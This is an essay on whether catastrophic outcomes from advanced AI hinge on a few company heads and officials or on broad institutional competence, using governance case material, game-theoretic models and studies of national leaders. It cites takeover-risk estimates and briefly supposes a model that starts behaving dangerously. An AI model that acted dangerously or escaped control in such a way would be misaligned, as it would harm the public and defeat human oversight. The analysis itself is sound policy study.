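# Whether AI outcomes depend on society-wide competence or on a few decisive actors

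## The two views and what they disagree about

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about catastrophic harm, meaning mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. They disagree about whose actions will determine whether it happens. One view is that the outcome depends on a few decisive actors, meaning people or small groups who could have changed it by choosing differently. The usual candidates are the heads of a handful of companies and the officials who could restrain them. The other view is that the outcome depends on society-wide competence, meaning the ability of a society's institutions, experts, workers and public to notice a danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

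The disagreement affects where people put their time and money. Someone who thinks AI outcomes depend on a few decisive actors will try to persuade those actors or get better people into their posts. Someone who thinks outcomes depend on society-wide competence will invest in regulators, courts, public understanding and defences that work regardless of who runs the companies.

### The few people usually meant

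A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. The five most often named outside China are Anthropic (headed by Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and xAI (Elon Musk). In China, the founders Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI hold comparable positions. Day to day, these people decide what their companies train, how much effort goes into safety work and when a model goes on sale. Some also decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and publication cannot be reversed.

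These leaders differ a good deal in how much they could do against opposition from inside their own companies. Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). According to *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026), the new stock will let him raise money and recruit researchers without giving up any of that control. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has no comparable power. He works for Google, whose chief executive is Sundar Pichai, and the founders of its parent company, Alphabet, have long held extra votes (Tian, 2026, *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*). The authority to halt work at Google DeepMind therefore lies with people above him.

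Amodei sits somewhere in between. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, but the buyers got very little say (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that one special share, which Amodei and six co-founders hold through a joint company, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. If most of the seven cannot agree, that share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. A separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. So Amodei needs three other founders to carry a shareholder vote, and he answers to directors whom outsiders mostly chose. He had some leverage over those directors before the share sale, because the chief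 executive could break a tie on the board (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

On the government side, the list starts with Presidents Donald Trump of the United States and Xi Jinping of China. Trump showed what one official can do alone in May 2026, when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he disliked the text, Newsday reported. He later signed an order that asks companies to share models with the government voluntarily. The list also includes officials below him, such as David Sacks, his AI adviser, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law and much of US antitrust law.

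On 29 September 2026, much of this group signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the seven signatories as Trump, Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord, which has no legal force, was Washington's response to what *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the same day Altman, who did not sign, said OpenAI would delay its own initial public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

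### The case that a few people decide

The strongest argument that outcomes depend on a few decisive actors is that only a few companies can build the most dangerous systems, and a small group runs each one. These groups make decisions in days, while a legislature takes years, and their decisions can be hard to reverse. On this view, laws also depend on individuals, because somebody has to draft them, make them a priority and enforce them.

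Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the think tank CeSIA, has developed the government half of this argument in the most detail. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie (2026) argues that good safety practices already exist but companies under competitive pressure do not adopt them. Governments would have to enforce these practices, and they lack the will. In Segerie's view, that will depends on the beliefs of roughly 100 to 1,000 people: about 100 who set direction, and the staffers, cabinet advisers, think-tank experts and leading journalists they rely on. Each of these people has to move through several stages: knowing that serious people see a big problem, being convinced of it, pushing for safety, and pushing for it even when it harms them personally. By Segerie's count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, have publicly discussed human-level AI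 or loss of control, and roughly three have reached the final stage.

To show what is at stake, he uses an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt compared a world much like today's, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place, with a world that has a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown. He tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent in the first world and 7 per cent in the second. He has since raised the second figure to about 19 per cent, which is still less than half the first.

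These are one forecaster's judgements, and Segerie says openly that his job gives him a stake in the conclusion. The weaker part of his argument is the step from "political will matters enormously" to "the beliefs of 1,000 people determine political will". Asked why advocates should not simply aim at Trump, Segerie answers that a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers' views, and that the media and their surroundings shape the advisers in turn. That is plausible, but it weakens his claim, because if surroundings shape the advisers, 1,000 people is only the point where he stopped tracing the influence. He allows that the number may be 10,000 for advocates who cannot reach the top. He also describes a second, largely separate route to political will, in which public attention makes inaction politically damaging, and he declines to say which route matters more. Even convinced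 officials may still do nothing if voters, donors and rival countries all give them reasons not to act.

Anthropic itself holds the company half of the argument. Its filing to investors justified the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Insulating these seven people from shareholders implies that the company thinks it matters who decides. Yet the same filing sets out what happens after the founders leave, including staggered board terms that make a takeover harder, so Anthropic is also relying on rules that should work with other people in charge.

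### The case that competence has to be broad

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an influential argument for the other side in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He observed that people worried about AI tend to gather power by raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, and favouring people who share their concern when giving out jobs and grants. Outsiders push back because they cannot easily check these people's motives. As the value of controlling AI becomes obvious, people who are much better at power struggles will join in, making it harder to carry out a plan that depends on having the right few people in key positions.

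Ngo argued that concern about AI will spread without much help. Many decision-makers make mistakes about AI because the danger still looks speculative, and it will look less speculative every year. An official's current level of worry is therefore a poor guide to how they will act later. It matters more that decision-makers are broadly competent and can respond sensibly to the many confusing and stressful situations to come. Ngo was writing about individuals, but the reasoning applies even better to institutions, because a working inspection office or a well-run public health service will probably still be there in the worst crisis, when nobody can predict who will be president or chief executive.

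Ngo also warned that people who think it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome will try to control everyone who might spoil the plan, and that this provokes more resistance. He made a partial exception for the US president, which is a small concession to the decisive-actor view.

This argument is weakest on timing, because concern that arises by itself does not help if it comes after irreversible decisions. Segerie notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 model drew brief attention in 2026, which policymakers directed at what he considers the wrong risks. A later reviewer of Ngo's essay argued that issues in the United States tend to split along party lines as they become prominent, so wider concern may bring deadlock instead of a sensible response. Concern and competence may also be less separable than Ngo's argument requires, since an official who dismisses a well-evidenced danger is showing one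 kind of incompetence.

Other critics of rule by the few are concerned more with legitimacy than with forecasts. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions in private meetings without political accountability. Altman had said the world should accept some bad things in return for the benefits of AI; Austin replies, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice." In another example, the FTC's Ferguson attended the signing of the September accord, announced the next morning that his agency was investigating several signatories, and within days joined a presidential task force that manages relations with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a body to coordinate testing and incident reports, modelled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Austin notes that the brokers' version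 works because a federal agency supervises it, and that the AI version has no such supervisor. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) also objects to secrecy, asking Trump to publish the confidential framework under which the government reviews frontier models.

Austin agrees with the decisive-actor view about who is deciding now, but disagrees about whether they should be. Austin also says every financial and political incentive pushes these executives and officials to go faster. If so, a successor or rival would have done much the same in their place, and it matters little who holds these positions, contrary to the decisive-actor view.

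### Mixed positions

Plenty of people refuse the choice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and on "the societies that govern it". He was arguing against people who treat AI as a throw of the dice with fixed odds. (Segerie mentions a relative of that idea, from the company Mechanize, whose essay title declares that the future of AI is already written. If that is right, neither leaders nor institutions have much to decide.)

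Amodei's account of how his own company could reduce risk also mixes the two views. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates turn down other companies because of it, and those companies then copy it. One leader's choice starts the process, but it works only if skilled workers care about safety and are free to work elsewhere. In the same essay, he proposed legislation and described first steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily towards following it, so he was relying on both society-wide rules and one company's choices. Amodei has an obvious interest in concluding that it is good for a careful company to be among the leaders, but the claim that both kinds of action can affect outcomes does not depend on that interest.

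Saying "both" does leave open how much each contributes, and to what.

### Three separate questions

Much of the argument between the two camps comes from treating three separate questions as one. The first is whose choices make the difference between the good and bad futures that could still happen. The second is who sets the overall level of risk that all those futures share. The third is where extra effort does the most good, which depends on what a given person can change with the time and money available.

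An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that one company is about to finish a dangerous model and that its board will appoint one of two new heads, each equally likely. One is cautious and the other reckless. The chance of a disaster depends on who gets the job and on how good the country's inspectors, security services and hospitals are:

| | Cautious head | Reckless head |
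|---|---|---|
| Weak institutions | 20% | 30% |
| Strong institutions | 4% | 6% |

Suppose a country has weak institutions and cannot rebuild them before an AI model is ready. Only the board's choice between two candidates for head is still open, and the risk is 20 per cent under one and 30 per cent under the other. The average is 25 per cent because the institutions are weak, and in a better-run country it would be 5 per cent. A donor with a few million dollars cannot influence the board or rebuild the institutions. But both candidates have agreed to admit outside testers, and paying for them would cut the risk by two percentage points under either head. The testers are therefore her best use of money, even though they explain neither the difference between the candidates nor the high average risk.

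Segerie's main conclusion, that an extra unit of effort does more good in advocacy than in research, answers the last question. He relies on Greenblatt's numbers, which concern the level of risk. Ngo's advice is also about effort, and it contradicts Segerie's. They disagree mostly about whether decision-makers will become concerned soon enough without a campaign to persuade them. They could agree completely on the other two questions.

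The table also shows that the answers depend on each other, since the choice of head makes a difference of ten percentage points where institutions are weak and two where they are strong. Proof that a leader made an enormous difference would therefore not refute the society-wide view, because the difference may have been that large only as a result of weak institutions.

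## How to measure whether one actor decides an outcome

To claim that a person decided an outcome is to claim to know how things would have gone with someone else in charge. Nobody can observe that directly, but economists, political scientists and philosophers have built simple models for reasoning about it. These models can help us see what would have to be true for one person to matter a great deal, though they cannot settle whether Altman or Xi will. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

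### A leader choosing within a range

Constraints rule out some options and leave a range from which the leader chooses.

Suppose a chief executive decides how many months to test a model before selling it. The law requires at least two months. If she takes more than six, customers leave and the board replaces her. The chance of a serious accident is 8 per cent after two months of testing and falls by one percentage point with each further month, so it is 4 per cent after six months. The choice of leader can therefore change the chance of a serious accident by at most four percentage points.

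Now suppose a fast rival appears and the board will wait only three months. The risk will be 7 or 8 per cent, whoever is in charge. If instead no rival appears and the legislature raises the minimum to five months, the risk will be 4 or 5 per cent. The leader's influence shrinks to one percentage point in both cases, but the public is much safer in the second. The width of the range of possible risks limits how much a leader can matter, while how high or low the range sits largely determines how dangerous the situation is. A study could therefore show that company heads hardly matter without showing whether the industry is safe.

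A wide range also does not guarantee that the leader matters. If every plausible candidate would test for five months, replacing one with another changes nothing. Greenstein (1967), in *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, suggested a rough test, which is to imagine how the other people available would have acted in comparable circumstances. According to the political science site Good Authority, leaders are close to interchangeable in routine business and also in extreme emergencies, when everyone would respond the same way. They differ most in between, where several courses of action are reasonable. An AI emergency might not have an obvious response. A company whose model starts behaving dangerously could withdraw it, patch it or call the government, and sensible people might disagree about which to do.

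Management researchers call the room executives have to choose between courses of action "managerial discretion". *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) reviews the research on it. In the standard theory, executives have more discretion when markets are growing, demand is volatile and products differ widely, and less when regulation is heavy, the industry is concentrated and suppliers or customers are powerful. They also have less in large, old organisations with fixed routines, and more when the organisation has spare cash and talent. By these criteria the evidence on frontier AI companies is mixed, since their market is growing very fast but a few firms dominate it and depend on even fewer chip suppliers.

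An executive's range of options also depends partly on what the executive believes. Wangrow and colleagues describe research in which chief executives who believed they controlled outcomes innovated more, took greater risks and differed more from competitors. But they also found that few studies had tested the theory itself, and that most had measured only features of the industry. No measure of this range is available yet for the head of an AI company, although studies of leaders tend to find larger effects where constraints are looser.

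Wide discretion for company heads is not in itself a sign of weak institutions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a principal, such as a regulator, who faces an agent with better information but somewhat different goals. The principal fixes the set of permitted decisions and the agent picks from it. When the two sides' goals are close enough, the best set is a single unbroken range. A government that knows less about a model than its developer does may therefore have good reason to leave the developer some choice.

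### Sum, weakest link and best shot

When several companies are involved, the outcome depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a city's defences. In a summation problem, the strength of the wall depends on the builders' total work. In a weakest-link problem, it depends on the lowest point, where attackers will come over. In a best-shot problem, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

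Take three developers whose safety efforts are 2, 5 and 9 on some scale, and let one of them add two units:

| Who adds two units | Summation | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| The least careful (2 to 4) | 18 | 4 | 9 |
| The middle one (5 to 7) | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| The most careful (9 to 11) | 18 | 2 | 11 |

The same effort can affect the outcome a lot or not at all, depending on who makes it and which rule applies. A donor who wants to influence one company should therefore work out which rule applies before choosing the company.

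Varian also asked what each participant would choose to do. Under summation and best shot, the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free-ride. In a weakest-link problem, the participant with the least to gain sets the level for everybody, because nobody benefits from exceeding the lowest effort. If costs vary between participants, adding participants makes a summation system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these free-riding predictions in experiments where people moved in turn. As predicted, free-riding was lowest in weakest-link games and highest in best-shot games.

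Misuse of AI looks most like a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that provides it, so the decisive actor is the least careful developer of capable models, who may not be on anyone's list of important people. A careless company whose models are too weak to help with a weapon is not decisive yet.

Accidents partly fit the same pattern. The course AI Safety Fundamentals points out that a single well-intentioned organisation might cause a catastrophe even if most decision-makers choose well. But each developer adds its own chance of disaster, so the careful ones still affect the total risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an AI race in which the danger depends instead on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety knowledge. Under that assumption, the leading company matters most.

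Defensive technology starts as a best-shot problem. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in models, everyone else can copy it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group" to powerful states, which may have enough resources and enough to gain to supply such a good whatever others do. The paper also notes that some safety advances involve advances in capability, which makes their owners reluctant to share them. Even when a defence is shared, people still have to use it. A software patch protects only the computers on which people install it, so a defence that one team created can end up depending on thousands of administrators at hospitals and water companies.

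### Four developers

Suppose four developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each avoids one with probability 0.95, and all four avoid one with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.815. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what is left, 18.5 per cent. Three changes are possible:

| Change | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.95⁴ | 18.5% |
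| One developer cuts its risk to 1% | 1 − 0.99 × 0.95³ | 15.1% |
| A common rule cuts all four to 3% | 1 − 0.97⁴ | 11.5% |
| The careful developer's example brings all four to 1% | 1 − 0.99⁴ | 3.9% |

A developer that acts alone and removes four-fifths of its own risk lowers the total risk by less than a fifth. Even if it shut down, the other three would leave a risk of 14.3 per cent. The common rule requires much less of each developer and lowers the total risk by about twice as much.

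The last row supports the decisive-actor view, but about three-quarters of the improvement comes from the other developers copying the first, so the value of going first depends heavily on how likely they are to copy. If they either all follow or all ignore the example, going first beats the common rule on average when the chance that they follow is more than roughly one in three. The common rule might not take effect either, because somebody has to pass and enforce it. If it has slightly less than an even chance of taking effect, it is worth no more on average than one developer's guaranteed cut.

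A rule can also be badly designed, so the 11.5 per cent holds only if the rule works. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak rules aimed only at the specialist can make the final product less safe, while stronger rules in the right place can improve both safety and performance.

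Under these assumptions, it is also much easier for one developer to make a fairly safe situation dangerous than to make a dangerous one safe. By its own conduct, a developer can lower the total risk by at most 4.3 percentage points. If it becomes reckless and its own risk rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the total rises by almost 13 points, to 31.4 per cent.

### The unilateralist's curse

Nobody in a group has to be reckless for the group to do something harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want the common good, any one of whom can take some action alone. Each acts if she believes that the action would do more good than harm. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has an independent probability p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one of n people goes ahead is

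1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the same formula as for the four developers, except that p is now the chance of an honest mistake. In the paper's main example, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Somebody acts if the most optimistic person thinks the action worthwhile, however sensible the average estimate is. If the true value is −1, one person has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five.

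Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real case of the unilateralist's curse. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would. The obvious parallel in AI is publishing a model's weights. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the argument to frontier AI companies in general and holds that the curse would remain even if the companies were purely altruistic.

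The person who acts in such a case causes the harm but may not be decisive, because she is fairly replaceable. Suppose that one of five laboratories publishes a dangerous model. In the example above, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the other four also thought publication was a good idea, so stopping the publisher would have prevented the harm only about half the time.

One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence when more people could act. Under one further assumption about how good such actions usually are, the paper puts the right threshold at 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, instead of zero. Another remedy is a majority vote, which cuts the chance that five people with the same 16 per cent error rate go ahead with the harmful action from 58 to about 3 per cent. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant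 DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975. Procedures like these are a clear case of society-wide competence, because they reduce the risk without improving anyone's judgement, and better individual judgement could not easily reduce it as much.

The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree. If any of five governments can block a treaty that would be as beneficial as the publication was harmful, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will block it by mistake. Giving more governments a veto makes a good agreement harder to reach.

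The main objection to the paper's advice is that acting alone has usually turned out well in the past, as the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record appears to count against them. They reply that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess of independence did them good. Neither side has counted how often acting alone turned out well or badly.

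Whether one actor decides an AI outcome probably depends on the action. Someone who publishes dangerous model weights acts alone, and so does an employee who warns the public about them. If 20 employees know of a hidden danger and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent. The chance that at least one actor publishes dangerous weights rises in the same way with the number of actors who could independently do so.

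### Counting who is needed for a decision

Often nobody can decide an outcome alone. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to compare people's power in such cases in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their method, supporters of a decision join one at a time, and the pivotal person is the one whose arrival first gives the group enough support to win. A person's power index is the share of all possible orders in which that person is pivotal. Math in Society's *Calculating Power* teaches the method by listing the orders and finding the pivotal person in each.

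Suppose that releasing a model requires the chief executive plus either the board or the staff. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Pivotal |
|---|---|
| Chief executive, board, staff | Board |
| Chief executive, staff, board | Staff |
| Board, chief executive, staff | Chief executive |
| Staff, chief executive, board | Chief executive |
| Board, staff, chief executive | Chief executive |
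| Staff, board, chief executive | Chief executive |

The chief executive has an index of 2/3, and the board and staff have 1/6 each. If the staff had no role and release required both the chief executive and the board, each would have 1/2. Giving the staff a say therefore makes the chief executive more powerful, because she can then proceed with the support of either the board or the staff. Adding a body limits her only if release requires its consent. If release required all three to agree, her index would fall to 1/3.

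The index also works for real voting rules. Because of Anthropic's special share, the founders' joint company has an index of 1 on almost any shareholder question that needs a simple majority, and the public shareholders, with 49.9 per cent of the votes, have an index of 0. Inside the joint company, if four of the seven founders must agree, each founder has an index of 1/7. Amodei has the same index as the other six because it doesn't account for who runs the company, sets the agenda or persuades the others.

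The index is also limited for questions about danger because its shares always add up to one, so it measures how power is divided but not how easily the group can act. Three people each have an index of 1/3 whether any one of them can release a model alone or all three must agree. Yet because people are fallible, the first arrangement will produce too many releases and the second too few.

### When risks and opinions are correlated

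The figure of 18.5 per cent assumes that the four developers' failures are independent, which they may not be. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviews research that connects AI safety with AI ethics, including work on AI agents that share components and so may share weaknesses. In that research, it counts only six papers on the broader point that individually safe systems may not be safe together.

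In the extreme case, all four developers share a flaw that has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 5 per cent instead of the 18.5 per cent it would be if the risks were independent, but any disaster comes from all four companies at once. With independent risks, the chance of that is about six in a million. If society can contain one failing system but not four, correlation makes things far worse. Correlation also changes who can reduce the risk. If one developer removes the flaw from its own models, the total stays at 5 per cent because the other three still have it, whereas the supplier of the faulty component could reduce the whole risk alone.

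Shared opinions have a similar effect on the unilateralist's curse. If all five laboratories rely on the same misleading test report, they all make the same mistake. The chance of a harmful publication is then 16 per cent, rather than the 58 per cent it would be if they erred independently. But a majority vote no longer lowers it to 3 per cent, because a vote corrects errors only when the voters have partly separate reasons for their views.

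The power index also assumes that actors choose sides independently, because it treats every order of joining as equally likely. In the model release example, if the board always sides with the chief executive, who chose its members, she can decide alone and her real share is 1, not 2/3. If the board and the staff always take the same side, they act as one body whose support she needs, and her share falls to 1/2, even though the written rules are the same in both cases.

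### When actors imitate one another

In Varian's weakest-link model, participants match each other's effort until more effort is no longer worthwhile. When they move in turn, they settle at the highest level that the least interested participant will accept. A good example can therefore raise standards, but only as far as the most reluctant company will go. For the four developers, the risk drops to 3.9 per cent only if each prefers a 1 per cent risk once the others have accepted it.

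Developers also copy bad examples. If one developer doubles its risk to 10 per cent, the total rises from 18.5 to 22.8 per cent. If the other three do the same, it reaches 34.4 per cent.

Imitation also makes it hard to divide the credit. Suppose any of the four developers could have set the good example and the others would have followed. Each could then truthfully claim to be able to cut the total risk by 14.6 percentage points. The four claims add up to about 58 points, more than three times the risk that existed, because they count the same reduction four times. And if a second developer would have set the example a month later, the first only brought the reduction forward by a month.

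### When actors change their own constraints

The range model takes the limits as given. Greenstein warned that this assumption underestimates individuals' influence, because a skilled politician can reshape the environment that other people then treat as fixed.

The chief executive in the earlier example must test her model for at least two months, and her board will not wait longer than three because of a fast rival. Anyone who studied her that year would conclude that she could change the risk by one percentage point, from 8 to 7 per cent. But she might have led a campaign a year earlier that defeated a law requiring at least five months of testing, which would have passed without her. The law would have bound the rival too, so her board could have waited, and the risk would have been 4 or 5 per cent. In that case, she made a difference of about three points over the two years, most of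 it before the study began.

But starting the analysis earlier can also make an individual seem less decisive. Going back another year might show that one executive's campaign was enough to defeat a safety law because legislators had no technical staff of their own and relied on companies for advice. In that case, another company head could have done the same, and the legislature's weakness explains more than the executive's talent does. Segerie ran into this problem when he traced political will back through a president's advisers. Each step back can change whether the outcome seems to result from someone's choice or from a constraint, so anyone estimating one person's influence has to state the starting date and what they hold fixed.

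## What studies of national leaders and chief executives show

Economic growth affects which leaders stay in power, so comparing a country's growth under successive leaders does not show on its own how much difference they made. American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom than in a recession, and coups are rarer when growth is high. A leader who loses office in a slump can look worse than a successor who arrives as the economy recovers, even if the two would have governed identically. To measure the leader effect, meaning the part of the variation in outcomes caused by who is in charge, researchers need changes of leader that are unrelated to how things were going.

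### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office, since the timing of a heart attack does not depend on the economy. Of the 1,108 national leaders they listed from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because political or economic trouble can provoke assassination. That left 65 deaths from natural causes and 12 from accidents. They had usable growth data for 57 of these 77 deaths.

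For each leader's death, the study compared average economic growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. It tested whether growth changed more than usual for that country, in either direction, since growth should fall after a good leader dies and rise after a bad one.

Suppose growth varies randomly from year to year with standard deviation σ. The difference between two averages of T years then has a variance of 2σ²/T. If a leader who is one standard deviation better than average adds θ percentage points to growth, and successive leaders are unrelated in quality, a change of leader adds another 2θ² to that variance. Jones and Olken's statistic, J, divides the variation they observed by the variation that chance alone would produce, so its expected value is

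J = 1 + Tθ²/σ²

J should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, but it was 1.31. With T at five years and σ at about 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which would make a country about 16 per cent richer over ten years. Jones told Kellogg Insight (*Do Leaders Matter?*, 2007) that they had expected leaders to affect only narrower policies and were surprised to see an effect on something as broad as economic growth.

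Luck alone would produce a J this high about 6 per cent of the time, which is borderline. A second test, which ranked the change after each death against changes at other dates in the same country, gave a more convincing 1.7 per cent. When Jones and Olken pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths caused it.

They could classify 51 of the 57 leaders by political system:

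| Leaders who died | Number | J | Probability of a J this high by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 6% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2% |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 46% |

For autocrats, the estimated effect is 2.1 percentage points a year. It is strongest among the nine who ruled without political parties and undetectable among the 15 whose countries had parties. Jones and Olken conclude that leaders matter where institutions are weak, as one would expect if a legislature or a party narrows a leader's options.

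Jones and Olken found that leaders had no detectable effect in the poorest third of countries, and suggest that the state there may be too weak for anyone to direct. This is a guess, since that group included only 15 deaths. If it is right, leaders matter most when the state can carry out their orders and no institution can refuse them. Some kinds of society-wide competence would then make outcomes depend more on the leader.

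The missing effect in democracies may mean that leaders there have little room to act, or that they have plenty of room but are so similar that a successor does much the same. The test cannot distinguish between the two, because it detects a leader's influence only if the next leader acts differently.

### Assassination attempts that succeeded or failed

A later study, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007), did use assassinations. Attempts on a leader's life tend to come in troubled times, but luck often determines whether they succeed. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall early because bad weather had forced him to travel by train, and a bomb exploded there 13 minutes later. Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. They compared those deaths with the failures among the 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon.

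Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year when an attempt to assassinate their autocrat succeeded than when it failed. After ten years the gap was 19 points, though by 20 years it had mostly faded. Later changes of leader were also more likely to follow the law. In democracies, the leader's death made no difference to institutions. So whether an autocrat survives can help determine which constraints later leaders face.

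The results on war are weaker. Small conflicts were more likely to intensify after a leader was assassinated than after a failed attempt, and large wars may have ended sooner, but neither finding is firm. Jones and Olken found no effect on whether new wars began. Their earlier study of natural deaths also found no effect on conflict, although they warned that wars are so rare that their data could miss an effect.

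About three-quarters of attempts failed, and there are signs that failure slightly strengthened an autocrat's hold on power. On average, therefore, an attempt barely changed a country's chances of democracy and mainly made them less predictable.

### Challenges to the growth results

The contrast between autocrats and democrats is less certain than it looks. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, point out that 22 democratic leaders may be too few to reveal any effect. A bigger problem is that the contrast depends on which growth figures are used. Jones and Olken took theirs from version 6.1 of the Penn World Table, a standard database of national incomes. Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2009), in *Is Newer Better?*, repeated the analysis with version 6.2. Leaders as a whole still had a significant effect in the main comparison, but now the deaths of democrats had a significant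 effect and the deaths of autocrats did not.

A routine update could have this effect because it greatly revised the growth figures for some countries. Between 1975 and 1999, Equatorial Guinea was the slowest-growing of 40 African countries according to version 6.1 and the second fastest according to version 6.2. Growth in single years changed far more between versions than growth over decades, and Jones and Olken's method depends on yearly figures.

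Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, asked a different question: which leaders were good or bad for growth? They borrowed a method that education researchers use to estimate how much a teacher adds to pupils' test scores. The idea is to discount a leader's record according to how much of it could be luck. For example, suppose leaders' true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and yearly luck has one of 5. Over a four-year term, luck in the average still has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The share of an unusual record that the leader probably deserves is

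1.5² / (1.5² + 2.5²) = 0.26

If growth was 4 percentage points above normal during a leader's term, the best estimate of the leader's contribution is about 1 point. Easterly and Pennings also adjusted for growth in the region and under the country's other leaders.

In one study of 646 national leaders who served at least three years, only 44 had an effect on economic growth that could be distinguished from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first, but Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, was not among the 44. In the study's simulations, judging leaders by average growth in office produced errors more than twice as large as assuming that all leaders were equally good. The study also gave leaders the benefit of the doubt by crediting them with their ministers' work. Emílio Médici of Brazil ranked eighth, although his finance minister often gets the credit for Brazil's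 boom.

Leaders can matter a good deal to economic growth, even though it is rarely possible to tell which ones did. Easterly and Pennings estimated that leaders' true effects on growth have a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, close to Jones and Olken's 1.5. The estimate was higher for autocracies (1.35) than for established democracies (1.04), but the difference was not statistically significant.

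Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, used data from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 to count autocrats whose countries grew significantly faster or slower than average. They found faster growth under 3.3 per cent of autocrats and slower growth under 6.8 per cent. Chance alone would put 2.5 per cent in each group, so luck could easily explain the first figure but not the second.

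This count has a weakness, since an autocrat who takes over a chronically stagnant country will look bad whatever he does. Rizio and Skali therefore also compared growth before and after each of these autocrats took power. The apparently successful ones had mostly taken over economies that were already growing, while growth fell when the bad ones arrived. Unconstrained leaders seem to wreck economies more easily than they improve them. Similarly, in the four-developer example, one reckless company could add more risk than one careful company could remove.

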